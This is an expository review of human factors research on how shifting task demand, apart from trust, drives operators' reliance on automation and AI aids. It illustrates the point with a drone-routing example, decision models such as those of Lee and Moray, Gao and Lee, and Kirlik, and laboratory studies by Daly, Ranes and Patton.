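# Designing Systems Against Over-Reliance on Autonomy When Task Demands Shift

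## Trust, task demand and reliance

Both trust and workload affect how much people rely on autonomous systems, meaning systems that carry out or decide part of a task themselves. An operator with too much to do may hand work over to a system they think poorly of, while an operator with time to spare may watch the same system closely or leave it off. Reliance can therefore rise or fall sharply when the workload changes, even if the system and the operator's opinion of it stay the same. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have written about this since the 1990s, mostly using the older term "automation".

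Suppose an operator supervises two survey drones. She does not trust the software that proposes their routes, because it has twice sent a drone too close to a power line. She opens every proposed route on the map, looks for obstacles and redraws what she dislikes. This takes a minute or two, and she has the time. The next week a colleague is ill and she supervises six drones. Routes now come in while she is answering a radio call or dealing with a low battery, and she accepts all of them unopened, although the software has not changed and she trusts it no more than before.

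This invented case is simpler than real work, where people open some routes and skim others, but it illustrates most of the distinctions that the field's terms need to capture.

### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The person cannot be sure of the outcome and stands to lose if it is bad.

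Earlier authors had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to expose oneself to risk, and sometimes the resulting behaviour. Lee and See separated these meanings using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude, and reliance, which means letting the autonomy act or accepting its output, is a behaviour. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher who equated trust with use would have to conclude that the drone operator came to trust the planner over a weekend.

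In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Whether a person intends to rely on a system also depends on how heavy their workload feels, how much effort it takes to engage the system, how risky the situation looks and how confident they are of doing the job by hand. A lack of time can then keep them from acting on that intention. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. Time pressure has the opposite effect in the drone case, because accepting a route takes one click and checking it takes minutes, so a shortage of time pushes the operator towards the planner. If the planner took five minutes to set up, the same shortage could push her away from it.

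Researchers have since found that reliance does not always match trust, for reasons that have little to do with workload. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives the example of a worker who believes an AI agent is highly accurate but keeps the task because it is personally meaningful or the stakes are high. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They turned instead to AI systems that they trusted less, which were available at any hour and let them make mistakes in private. These interviews show that a person's situation can lead them to use a source they trust less, although they cannot establish how common this is.

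Much of the design advice in this field aims to match an operator's trust to what the system can do, which is called calibration. Lee and See link overtrust to excessive use and distrust to neglect, so calibrated trust should protect against both. It protects less well when something other than trust drives the behaviour. For example, a drone operator may have perfectly calibrated trust, knowing that her route planner misses power lines and roughly how often, and still accept its routes.

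### Task demand, workload and checking

Task demand is what the work requires of the operator. It depends on how many tasks run at once, how much time there is, how hard each task is and how much depends on it. Workload is the load the operator feels in meeting that demand. Managing six drones places the same demand on a novice and a veteran, but the novice will probably feel a heavier workload. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, separated the two in a study of 17 US Army aviators who ran four flight-like tasks at once on a computer. They fixed the difficulty of each trial in advance, and the aviators rated their own workload on a slider as they worked. A demand shift is a change in task demand, up or down, while the autonomy stays in use.

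Checking means looking at the autonomy's behaviour or output closely enough to catch an error. A glance at the map does not count if the power line only shows up when the operator zooms in. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of supervision which assume that whether people take in a piece of information depends on its expected value and on what they must give up to get it. Opening a given route is no less useful with six drones than with two, but the operator gives up more to do it, because each minute on the map is now a minute away from five other aircraft.

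Leaving a system unchecked is not a mistake in itself. Lee and See mention the argument that an operator who checks reliable automation only occasionally may be making the best choice, given the effort checking takes and how rarely the system fails.

### Delegation, compliance and unchecked use

Studies often put several behaviours under the one word "reliance", and demand may act on each of them differently.

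Delegation means switching the autonomy on unprompted, while compliance means accepting a prompt or acting on an alarm. Ranes and colleagues could separate the two because their software let the aviators hand over any of the four tasks at any time, and also prompted them when performance on a task fell below a threshold. They found that delegation depended on the type of task and compliance on how heavy the aviators felt their workload was, which a single count of all activations would have obscured.

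Neither measure shows whether the operator is monitoring the system once it is on. Ranes and colleagues defined reliance as the share of time the automation was engaged, and found that greater reliance did not reduce the aviators' perceived workload. They suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, but the aviators may equally have spent the freed effort on their remaining tasks. Time engaged can't distinguish between these explanations. Research on driving has the same ambiguity. *How Can I Trust You?* covers cars that steer, control their speed and monitor the road, and it counts both having the automation on and paying less attention to the driving as reliance. A driver can do the first without the second, and a nervous driver will keep paying attention with the automation on.

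Lee and See discuss two kinds of automation, one that signals when all is well, so that the operator must act when the signal stops, and one that stays silent until it detects a hazard. An operator who relies too heavily on such systems can err by following a false recommendation (an error of commission) or by doing nothing because no warning came (an error of omission). With six drones, our operator might hand all routing to the planner, click through its suggested diversions, and stop checking the flight paths between suggestions. Failing to check the flight paths matters most for safety, because it removes the chance of catching an error, and it is also the hardest of the three behaviors to see in a usage log.

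### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The vocabulary for inappropriate reliance comes from *Humans and Automation*, in which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed how people use automation and grouped their findings under four terms.

| Term | Meaning | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Operators voluntarily switch automation on or off | The operator gives routing to the planner, or takes it back |
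| Misuse | Operators over-rely on automation, so that monitoring fails or decisions suffer | She has time to look at a route, accepts it unopened, and it crosses a power line |
| Disuse | Operators neglect or under-use automation | She draws routes by hand although the planner's are better |
| Abuse | Designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance | The company assigns six drones to each operator because "the planner does the routing" |

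Parasuraman and Riley listed workload, along with trust and risk, among the influences on people's use of automation, and also among the factors that affect monitoring. They warned that the influences on use interact, and that people differ so much that use is hard to predict. A later review, *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, counts 14 interrelated factors in their account. Their vocabulary is still in use, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* applies it to AI systems that advise surgeons. Workload, however, has received less attention since. According to Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, research on AI-assisted decisions has mainly used measures of trust to judge how people use these systems in practice.

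"Abuse" is the least quoted of the four terms in this literature, but it may be the most useful for understanding demand shifts. Operators seldom choose how many drones they supervise. Someone else decides, often based on what the automation can supposedly take over, and the operator does the remaining work. Parasuraman and Riley observed that abuse in this sense can promote both misuse and disuse.

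Their terms name the failures but give no test for them. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) supplied one based on which choice has the better expected result. Not relying on an aid is disuse if relying on it would be expected to bring more gain or less loss, and relying on it is misuse if ignoring it would be expected to do better. In one experiment they cite, 67% of students showed disuse by choosing to ignore an automated aid's decisions, even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

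Here, over-reliance means relying on the autonomy without checking it when checking it or working by hand would give a better expected result. Disuse means not using it when using it would give a better expected result.

Raees and Papangelis instead define reliance by outcomes: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Experimenters like this definition because they can count both, and it works well in a laboratory where they know every right answer, but it is awkward when task demands shift. Under it, the drone operator who accepts six unopened routes has relied correctly if all six happen to be sound, but has over-relied if she does the same the next day and one route hits a mast. Raees and Papangelis acknowledge part of this difficulty, writing that a user who goes along with everything an accurate system suggests is merely complying.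 The definition by expected result is more useful to a designer because it places the danger at the moment checking stops, which may be months before the first bad route.

By that definition, an operator with six drones in the air may not be over-relying at all. If opening a route means missing a failing battery on another drone, accepting the route unread may well be her best option. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguished operators who misjudge their options from those who knowingly pick the worse one. This operator fits neither group, because she judges the planner correctly and takes the least bad option available. Similarly, *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes how people under high workload and high stakes often consciously decide to rely on automation they know to be imperfect.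 Such an operator already knows the planner's faults, so warning her about them will not help much, but a quicker way to check routes or fewer drones would.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat over-reliance on language models as the behavioural result of excessive trust. Yet they also say that people who are not disposed to trust a model may accept its output without verifying it when a task demands more time and attention than they have. These views are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, as assumed in the drone case, excessive trust is only one cause of over-reliance, and correcting it leaves the other cause in place.

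### What happens when demand shifts

Rising demand can make an operator rely on a system she distrusts. An operator who could draw every route herself with two drones cannot do so with six, so she uses the planner. She could still check its routes if she had time, but the higher demand can take away that time too, and then she stops checking. This reliance is demand-driven, meaning that it comes from what the task requires rather than from trust.

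Falling demand has the opposite effect. With a single drone to route on a quiet afternoon, the operator has no reason to put up with the planner, so she draws the route herself. This counts as disuse only if the planner's route would have been better; dropping a poor planner when there is time to do without it is sensible. But leaving the planner unused may cause problems later. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop, in which a distrusted system goes unused, the operator learns little about what it can do, and trust has no chance to grow. If the company improves the planner during a quiet month, she may not notice. She then starts the next busy week with an outdated opinion of the planner and no recent practice in spotting its errors.

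Higher task demands do not always increase reliance on automation. In some earlier studies cited by Ranes and colleagues, people turned to automation when tasks got harder. Others suggested that high demands could make people switch it off because they felt more exposed or less in control. Designers have good grounds to expect a shift in demand to change behaviour, but the direction depends on the system, the people, and which action takes the operator time.

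All this tends to surprise designers, because nothing looks wrong while demand stays constant. Suppose the company tries out the planner with six drones per operator. The operators accept nearly every route, week after week, and the company naturally takes this as acceptance of the planner. If the trial uses two drones per operator instead, the operators say they distrust the planner, and they check its routes. Their distrust keeps a flawed system in check only because they also have time to act on it, and trust questionnaires don't measure spare time. A questionnaire may therefore measure the operators' attitude accurately without predicting how they would act on it under a heavier or lighter workload. When the workload later eases and operators who accepted everything start drawing routes by hand, the company may wrongly look for the cause in the latest software update.

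## Models of how task demand and trust combine

A busier week is more likely to stop an operator from checking the automation if she was already close to stopping. Mathematical models of such choices treat task demand in different ways. In one, demand can affect the choice only by changing the operator's attitudes, while another has no term for trust.

### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994), in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, proposed that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job by hand. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, describe the pattern that Lee and Moray found. Operators mostly used automatic control throughout when trust was the greater of the two, and manual control throughout when self-confidence was. They seldom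 mixed the modes. An S-shaped (logit) curve fits this better than a straight line:

chance of automatic control (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

Here x is trust minus self-confidence, k sets how steep the curve is, and b is a general preference for one mode. Gao and Lee fitted the curve to simulated operators and got k = 5.13 and b = −0.09. At those values, an operator whose trust equals her self-confidence has a 61% chance of using the automation. The chance is 88% if her trust is 0.3 higher than her self-confidence and 25% if it is 0.3 lower, so a modest change in either attitude can switch most people from one mode to the other. Dzindolet and colleagues similarly predicted that use would depend on the difference between the aid's reliability and the operator's own.

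The formula does not include workload, so a demand shift can change its prediction only through trust or self-confidence, more likely self-confidence. An operator who must draw routes for six drones may doubt that she can manage it by hand, and her reliance would then jump even though her trust had stayed the same. But if she is as sure of her skill as ever and simply lacks the time, the formula predicts that she will keep drawing routes as before, which is probably wrong. It also predicts only which mode is on, so it does not distinguish an operator who watches the planner from one who ignores it.

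### Why reliance lags behind conditions

Gao and Lee turned this comparison into a process that runs over time. They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person choosing between two options builds up a preference until it passes a threshold. The original theory covers a single decision. An operator makes many in a row, and each affects what she sees next, so Gao and Lee linked the decisions through beliefs that she updates as she goes. Each step of their model has four parts:

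1. The operator updates her belief about how capable the automation is, and does the same for her own manual control. If she can see the current performance, her belief closes a fraction 1/b₁ of the gap to the truth, where b₁ = 1 means a perfectly clear interface and larger values a murkier one. If she cannot see it, her belief drifts back towards what she thought at the start.
2. Trust moves part of the way towards the belief: new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief + random noise. Self-confidence follows the same rule.
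3. Her preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence.
4. She goes over to manual control when the preference falls below −θ, and returns to automation when it rises above θ.

The parameter s governs inertia. When s is small, trust stays close to its old value. Suppose an operator's preference is 0.3 in favour of automation when conditions change so that manual control becomes better by 0.5. Assume also that there is no noise and that she perceives the change perfectly. With Gao and Lee's values, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, her preference falls to −0.1 and then to −0.3, which is past −θ, so she switches to manual control at the second step. With s = 0.2, she would need six steps.

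The threshold causes a different kind of lag. If the preference settles between −0.27 and 0.27, the operator stays in the mode she was already using. Two operators with the same trust, self-confidence and workload can therefore behave differently because one has just come from a busy spell. Testing whether real people carry over habits in this way requires experiments in which conditions change mid-task.

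Gao and Lee tested the model on data from an experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could turn the automatic control off at any time, and See introduced faults of growing size into either the automatic or the manual control. The simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how people divided their time between the modes. Participants tended to spend a whole trial in one mode, and the model needed its threshold, θ, to fit the data well. In the condition that Gao and Lee used to explore the parameters, setting θ to zero reduced the fit from 79% to 6%.

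The evidence for inertia in trust itself is weaker. Removing this inertia by setting s to 1 lowered the fit in the same condition only from 79% to 77%. Beliefs still adjusted gradually in that run, and the threshold still kept people in their current mode, so these data do not show which source of delay matters most. Gao and Lee also chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit, and they acknowledge that a good fit alone is not a sufficient test.

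Task demand could enter this model through the operator's manual capability or through the threshold, although Gao and Lee used neither to represent it. Manual capability presumably drops when the operator has more to do. In the theory, the threshold θ grows with the time available for the decision, so a shorter time limit lowers the threshold and the operator switches modes with less evidence. Gao and Lee did not consider time limits, so their simulations do not include this effect. Taken at face value, the theory implies that hurried operators will change modes sooner and more often, in both directions.

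How quickly an operator regains trust in automation also depends on whether she can see how it performs when she isn't using it. An air traffic controller can watch how a radar aid is doing even while ignoring it, but people learn how well a photocopier sorts pages only by letting it sort them. Gao and Lee simulated both kinds of automation through a period of faults and a return to normal. Simulated operators who could always see the automation's performance went back to it sooner, while those who could see it only during use tended to stay with manual control. Similarly, an operator who hands over the work during a rush gets no new evidence of how well she could do it herself, so she may keep relying on the automation after the rush ends.

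### When an aid is not worth engaging

In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kirlik (1991) set out to explain why nobody used an autopilot as its designers had planned. Five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter while commanding four other helicopters by typing orders at a terminal. The designers expected them to turn on the autopilot whenever they had to type and fly by hand the rest of the time. Instead, two flew almost entirely on autopilot and one almost entirely by hand. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times.

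This may be because engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15. Some orders were urgent, and delaying them raised the risk of losing a helicopter. The autopilot also flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and burned more fuel.

Kirlik modelled the task as a Markov decision process, a standard method for finding the best action in each situation when every action affects which situation comes next. The autopilot earns 1 point per second. Manual flying earns M points per second, but nothing while the pilot types. An order that has to wait while the pilot engages the autopilot costs P points per second. Kirlik fixed the average typing session at 10 seconds, the average gap between sessions at 40 seconds, and the time to disengage the autopilot at 1 second. If t is the number of seconds it takes to engage the autopilot, these values give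 the following long-run earnings per second:

| Strategy | Points per second |
|---|---|
| Always use the autopilot | 1 |
| Always fly by hand | 0.8M |
| Use the autopilot only while typing | (40M + 10 − Pt) / (51 + t) |

A pilot who flies 40% better than the autopilot (M = 1.4) earns 1.12 by always flying by hand. If orders can wait without penalty and the autopilot takes 1 second to engage, she earns more by switching (1.27). If it takes 8 seconds, about as long as it took in the experiment, the advantage disappears. If orders are also urgent (P = 5), she earns only 0.44 by switching. Kirlik found that at this level of urgency, switching was the best strategy only when engagement took a second or less. Otherwise it was best to use one mode all the time, and the better mode depended on how well the person flew. The three pilots who stuck to one mode may therefore have been acting sensibly.

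This model has no term for trust. A pilot could trust the autopilot completely and still be right to leave it off. According to the abstract of the 1993 journal version, *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, an aid removes some task demands but adds new ones, because somebody has to program, engage and disengage it.

The model also shows how a demand shift can produce a jump in autopilot use. Kirlik did not vary the time between typing sessions, but the same calculation applies. If the average gap shrinks from 40 seconds to 10, the pilot with M = 1.4 can fly for only half the time, and constant manual control earns 0.7 instead of 1.12. The autopilot still earns 1, so her best strategy switches from never using it to always using it, although neither the autopilot nor her flying has changed.

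Kirlik presented this as an account of what well-adapted operators should do, and did not claim that people reason this way. The penalty P could not be measured precisely, and Kirlik did the analysis after the surprising result, with data from only five pilots. The model is also limited for studying over-reliance because its autopilot earns its point every second without supervision. It therefore covers when to delegate but leaves out the burden of checking.

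### Trust and task complexity

In Kirlik's task, demand rose because the pilot had more to do. A task can also become harder for the machine, and then people may rely on it less. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), students supervised a simulated robot that picked objects off grocery shelves. On each attempt, the student could let the robot proceed or take over with a joystick. The robot succeeded 97% of the time in low-complexity trials and 75% of the time in high-complexity trials, where obstacles blocked the direct path.

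The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and estimated it from the behaviour of 33 students over 71 trials each. If h is the probability that a student's trust is high, the chance that she lets the robot proceed is:

chance of reliance = h × (chance when trust is high) + (1 − h) × (chance when trust is low)

Both chances depend on complexity. They were 1.00 and 0.97 in easy trials, where trust made almost no difference, and 0.94 and 0.43 in complex trials. For a student who is equally likely to be in either state, reliance drops from about 98% on an easy shelf to about 68% on an obstructed one, with trust held constant. Testing users only on easy shelves would therefore not distinguish trusting users from wary ones.

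A successful pick earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, and an interruption earned nothing. Letting the robot proceed therefore gains points on average whenever it succeeds more than 57% of the time, and on obstructed shelves it succeeded 75% of the time. Judged by averages alone, the frequent interruptions under low trust were disuse. But some students may have foreseen particular failures, and in those cases interrupting was right.

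Complexity also affected how trust changed. A success on an obstructed shelf raised trust from low to high with an estimated probability of 0.64, while a success on an easy shelf did not restore it at all. The estimates for low trust are rough because students were seldom in that state. Mangalindan and colleagues report uncertainties of 0.27 for the 0.64 estimate and 0.15 for the 43% chance of reliance.

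Inferring trust from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain is somewhat circular. The researchers checked their estimates of the hidden state against questionnaires, and the median estimates rose with the trust that students reported. However, no student chose any of the three lowest ratings on the 11-point scale, so "low trust" here probably means something milder than real distrust. The model was useful in a second experiment with 18 other participants. The median score was 84 when the robot used the model to decide when to ask for help on obstructed shelves, compared with 69 when the robot never asked.

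### A worked example

None of these models includes the effort of checking the automation's output, the factor that changed in the drone case. A simple expected-cost calculation can add it. According to Gao and Lee, Sheridan and Parasuraman used the same kind of analysis to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task. The numbers below are invented.

An operator believes that her route planner is right 70% of the time. A bad route that gets through costs 10 points, and engaging the planner costs 1. Each minute of her time is worth d points, which is what she could gain by spending it on other work, so d rises as she gets busier. Checking a route takes 1 minute and catches every error, and she can then correct it at no further cost. Drawing a route by hand takes 3 minutes, and she gets it wrong 5% of the time. She has three options:

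- Manual work costs 3d for her time plus 0.5 for expected errors, or 3d + 0.5.
- Checked use costs 1 to engage the planner plus d for checking, or d + 1.
- Unchecked use costs 1 to engage the planner plus 3 for expected errors, or 4.

When d is below 0.25, she should draw the route herself. Between 0.25 and 3 she should use the planner and check its routes, and above 3 she should accept them unchecked. Her trust is the same throughout. A formula based only on trust minus self-confidence would favour manual work at every value of d, because her confidence in the planner (70%) is always below her confidence in herself (95%).

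If the planner's accuracy falls to 50% and she does not notice, the loss from unchecked use rises to 1 + 5 = 6, but she still thinks it is 4.

| Value of a minute (d) | Manual | Checked | Unchecked, as she believes | Unchecked, in fact | What she does | Cheapest in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4 | 6 | Manual | Manual |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Checks | Checks |
| 4 | 12.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | Accepts unchecked | Checks |
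| 6 | 18.5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | Accepts unchecked | Accepts unchecked |

Checking is now worthwhile up to d = 5, but she stops at 3. Between 3 and 5 she is over-relying, because she would lose fewer points by checking. Below 3 her mistaken belief does no harm, since she checks anyway. Above 5, unchecked use loses the fewest points even for someone who knows that half the routes are bad, so correcting her belief would not change her behaviour. Unchecked use is still not safe there, as each route now loses an expected 6 points, compared with 2 when d was 1.

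The upper switching point has a simple formula:

upper switching point = believed error rate × cost of an error / checking time

With her original belief, this is 0.3 × 10 / 1 = 3. If a better display halves the checking time to 30 seconds, it rises to 6. She would then keep checking at d = 4 and even at d = 5.5, where better calibration would not have helped.

The formula also helps explain why "higher demand" can push reliance either way. More drones make each minute more valuable, which raises d past the switching point. Harder routes make the planner less accurate. If she notices, the believed error rate rises, the switching point moves up and she has more reason to check. The robot supervisors on obstructed shelves were in roughly this position. But if harder routes also take longer to check, the switching point moves back down. A real demand shift may have all of these effects at once,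 so a designer needs to know which part of the demand will change.

Suppose Gao and Lee's threshold is 1 point, so the operator changes her habits only when she expects to save more than that. As work gets busier, she keeps checking routes until d reaches 4. As it eases, she keeps accepting them unchecked until d falls to 2. At d = 2.5, after a busy spell, she is therefore still accepting routes, which loses her 4 points when checking would lose 3.5. This is over-reliance even if the planner is right 70% of the time and her trust in it is accurate.

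The exact thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If she has to redraw every bad route by hand after catching it, the total loss from checked use is 1.15 + 1.9d. She then starts using the planner at about d = 0.6 and stops checking at 1.5, so she checks over a much narrower range of workloads. The example also treats d as fixed and known, whereas a real operator has to guess what her next minute is worth.

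### The dispute over calibration

Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated because people cannot fully understand complex automation or watch everything it does. People rely on trust in place of that understanding, so it needs to match what the system can do.

They ask for more than trust that is correct on average. Trust should also have good resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. And it should be specific, so that an operator can trust a planner over open fields but not near power lines, or trust it less when a change in conditions makes it less accurate. An operator with this kind of trust would have noticed the fall from 70% to 50%. At d = 4 she would have gone back to checking, and the expected cost per route would have dropped from 6 to 5.

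This is still a common way to frame the problem. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a recent conference paper, describes calibration in time-pressured settings as a central challenge for human factors research. However, it is hard to tell how well attempts to improve calibration work. In a 2023 survey of studies of such attempts, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller found that the way researchers measured calibration often limited what they could conclude.

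Erin Chiou and John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review with See, argued in 2023 that calibration is too narrow a goal. They proposed that designers aim for systems that respond to their users and human-machine teams that can recover when things go wrong. Chiou has since developed the idea with Jessica Lee in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They accept that operators need the right information at the right time, but argue that people in complex work often face hard decisions whatever information they have. They add that too much information can tire people and lead them to hand work, and the feeling of responsibility for it, to the machine. If so, an explanation meant to improve an operator's trust could add to the load that made her stop checking the machine.

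Chiou and Lee call the quality they want "responsivity", which they define as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. They propose to judge it by five criteria:

- The system has the information, time and components it needs, and gives timely notice when it lacks them.
- It anticipates the operator's needs and notices when she has missed a signal.
- It makes clear who is doing which task, and takes the initiative when that is appropriate.
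- It monitors its surroundings and changes in its own capabilities.
- It puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with the operator's immediate ones.

In the drone case, a responsive planner might hold back non-urgent routes until the operator has finished a radio call, when checking them interferes less with her other work. It might also mark the routes most likely to be bad. If it marks half of all routes and she checks only those, her average checking time halves. She then goes on checking until d = 6 if the marks cover every bad route, or until d = 5.4, by her own estimate, if they miss one bad route in ten. Both limits are well above the original 3, and neither requires her to change her opinion of the planner.

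The example therefore supports Chiou and Lee's claim that information about the system is not enough, at least when demand is high. It gives less support to responsivity as a whole, because the benefit comes from quicker checks and better timing, which a designer could provide without adopting their wider theory. Chiou and Lee also have little direct evidence so far. They drew their criteria from the project team's own list of known problems and found support for these criteria in existing literature, but had not yet tested the resulting rubric with human participants.

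Quicker checking also doesn't remove the need for calibrated trust. If checking time is halved and the planner is right only half the time, checking is worthwhile up to a workload of d = 10, but an operator who still believes the planner is right 70% of the time stops checking at 6. Accurate trust would now help her at workloads between 6 and 10, where it made no difference when checking was slower. Above 10, she needs a better planner or less work.

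A designer also may not be able to calibrate an operator's trust once and leave it. An operator learns how accurate the planner is largely by checking its routes. When demand pushes her past the switching point, she stops checking, and so stops collecting the evidence she would need to notice that the planner had got worse. Her trust may have been accurate when the busy period began, but the longer the period lasts, the less reason there is to expect that it still is.

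## Laboratory experiments on when operators use autonomy

The drone operator's case rests on the claim that a heavier workload can make people rely more on a system even when they trust it no more than before. Experimenters can test this, but anything that makes a task busier may also change what people think of the system or of themselves. They therefore have to vary the workload, measure trust separately, and record what people do, and few have done all three.

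### A distrusted adviser under light and heavy load

The closest experiment is Daly's master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), which he later published with David Biros and Gregg Gunsch (2004). Forty Air Force graduate students and officer cadets played weapons directors, who guide fighter aircraft from a radar plane. Each defended an area around Malta on a simulated map, while a software agent recommended which aircraft to send where. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and some positioning. Accepting a recommendation took a single click, and one menu item accepted every recommendation on the screen.

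Daly varied participants' task load and what they were told about the software. Under heavy load, participants had about 2.5 times as many aircraft to manage and to fend off. Half of the participants at each load level read in their briefing that an enemy had attacked the software, and that tests showed a drop of about 15% in the effectiveness and reliability of its recommendations. This made four separate groups of ten. After training but before the briefing, all four groups trusted the agent about equally, at roughly 5 on a six-point scale.

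| Briefing | Load | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Light | 4.72 | 82% |
| No attack | Heavy | 4.90 | 84% |
| Attack | Light | 3.54 | 42% |
| Attack | Heavy | 3.38 | 62% |

Among people who had read about the attack, those with more aircraft trusted the agent slightly less but accepted 20 percentage points more of its recommendations. A formula based on trust alone would predict no difference. In the groups that had not read about an attack, the number of aircraft made almost no difference to acceptance, perhaps because people who already accept more than four in five recommendations have little room to accept more.

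The trust questionnaire makes this result more convincing. Three of its seven trust items were about how willing people had been to accept the agent's recommendations in risky, safe and uncertain situations. The heavily loaded group did not score higher on these items, although one might expect people who had just accepted more advice to do so.

The busier group probably did not give up manual work either. If recommendations increased in proportion to the number of aircraft, there were 250 under heavy load for every 100 under light load. People would have turned down about 96 of the 250, compared with 58 of the 100. They would therefore have done more by hand than the other distrustful group and let the agent handle the rest.

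Each group had only ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Allowing for the number of comparisons Daly made, the true difference between the two distrustful groups could be anywhere from 2 to 37 percentage points. It is also less clear that load affected the distrustful groups more than the trusting ones. Daly compared the groups in pairs, and a direct test of that interaction, calculated from his reported means and variance, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.06).

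Daly's experiment also compared different people under light and heavy loads, so it does not show anyone changing their behaviour as the load rose. The participants were novices who had learned the task that day. Daly had wanted to corrupt the software's advice during the simulation, but the computers were not powerful enough, so the recommendations were as good in the "attack" groups as in the others. The people who turned down 58% of them may therefore have been rejecting sound advice. The experiment is good evidence of demand-driven reliance, but it does not establish over-reliance, because acceptance rates alone cannot show whether accepting 42% or 62% of the recommendations was closer to the best choice.

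They also cannot show whether people looked at a recommendation before accepting it. An earlier experiment by Fields (2001) gave Daly reason to wonder about this. Participants who suspected tampering could contact someone to verify their information, but some said afterwards that they had been too busy or had forgotten that they could.

### Aviators with four tasks at once

Ranes and colleagues studied 17 US Army aviators who were far more experienced, with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% accurate and two with automation that was 90% accurate. The aviators rated their general propensity to trust automation before the trials, and their trust in this particular system after each one.

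Neither rating predicted how long the aviators kept the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt to use it. Unprompted use depended on the kind of task, and following prompts depended on workload. The aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they had followed a prompt and 15.9 when they had not.

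This looks like the drone operator's behaviour, but the link between workload and prompts is only a correlation. Prompts appeared only when performance had dropped, and an aviator who was struggling badly might both report a heavier workload and be more willing to take help, even if the workload did not cause that willingness.

Ranes and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the trials and found no effect on automation use. This is weaker evidence against demand-driven reliance than it may seem, because every trial mixed easy and hard segments. On their scale, difficulty went 3, 9, 6, 9, 3 in one kind of trial and 9, 3, 9, 6, 9 in the other. If the segments were equally long, the averages were 6 and 7.2. Daly's heavy load, by comparison, was 2.5 times his light load.

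Accuracy had no effect on use either, although the difference between 70% and 90% seems large enough to matter. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have found both levels good enough for handing over work. The aviators may instead have been unable to tell the two apart in five minutes while attending to four tasks. The sample was also small, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, accuracy or difficulty.

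### Turning an aid on or off

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, noticed that two lines of research disagreed about whether people use automation more when a task is hard. People given advice that was always present tended to follow it more on hard tasks, but studies from the 1990s had found that difficulty made no difference when people could turn an aid on or off. But one of those studies had only 10 participants, and another changed many things at once. Patton ran three larger experiments on the same question.

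In the first experiment, 155 undergraduates dispatched trucks as soon as they were full while also matching package barcodes. They could turn on an aid that told them when to dispatch a truck and was right 86% of the time. Patton made the barcode task harder by using letters that look alike, such as O, Q and C. Performance fell on both tasks, and people rated their workload higher. But the share who turned on the truck aid did not differ significantly between the hard version (55%) and the easy one (60%).

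One reason may be that the hard version did not feel much harder. The average workload rating rose only from 3.33 to 3.55 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in dispatching trucks by hand did not change significantly, although they had become worse at it. People who never used the aid had much more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid, while people who always used it had only a little more. If participants' self-confidence had fallen with their performance, more of them might have turned the aid on.

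People who first did the task by hand later used the aid more often than people who started with it. Patton had expected the opposite. The difference between trust and self-confidence was the same in both groups, so it did not explain the result. Doing the task unaided first may have made the benefit of the aid easier to notice.

For the other two experiments, Patton made the aided task itself harder. Participants steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which other ship was hunting or shadowing them, with an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. In the second experiment, with 50 people and between 5 and 20 other ships, participants identified the hostile ship and its behaviour 43% of the time with the aid and 26% without it. They turned the aid on in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% of trials with 20. This difference was significant, but a test across all four levels of difficulty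 was not, so the effect is weak.

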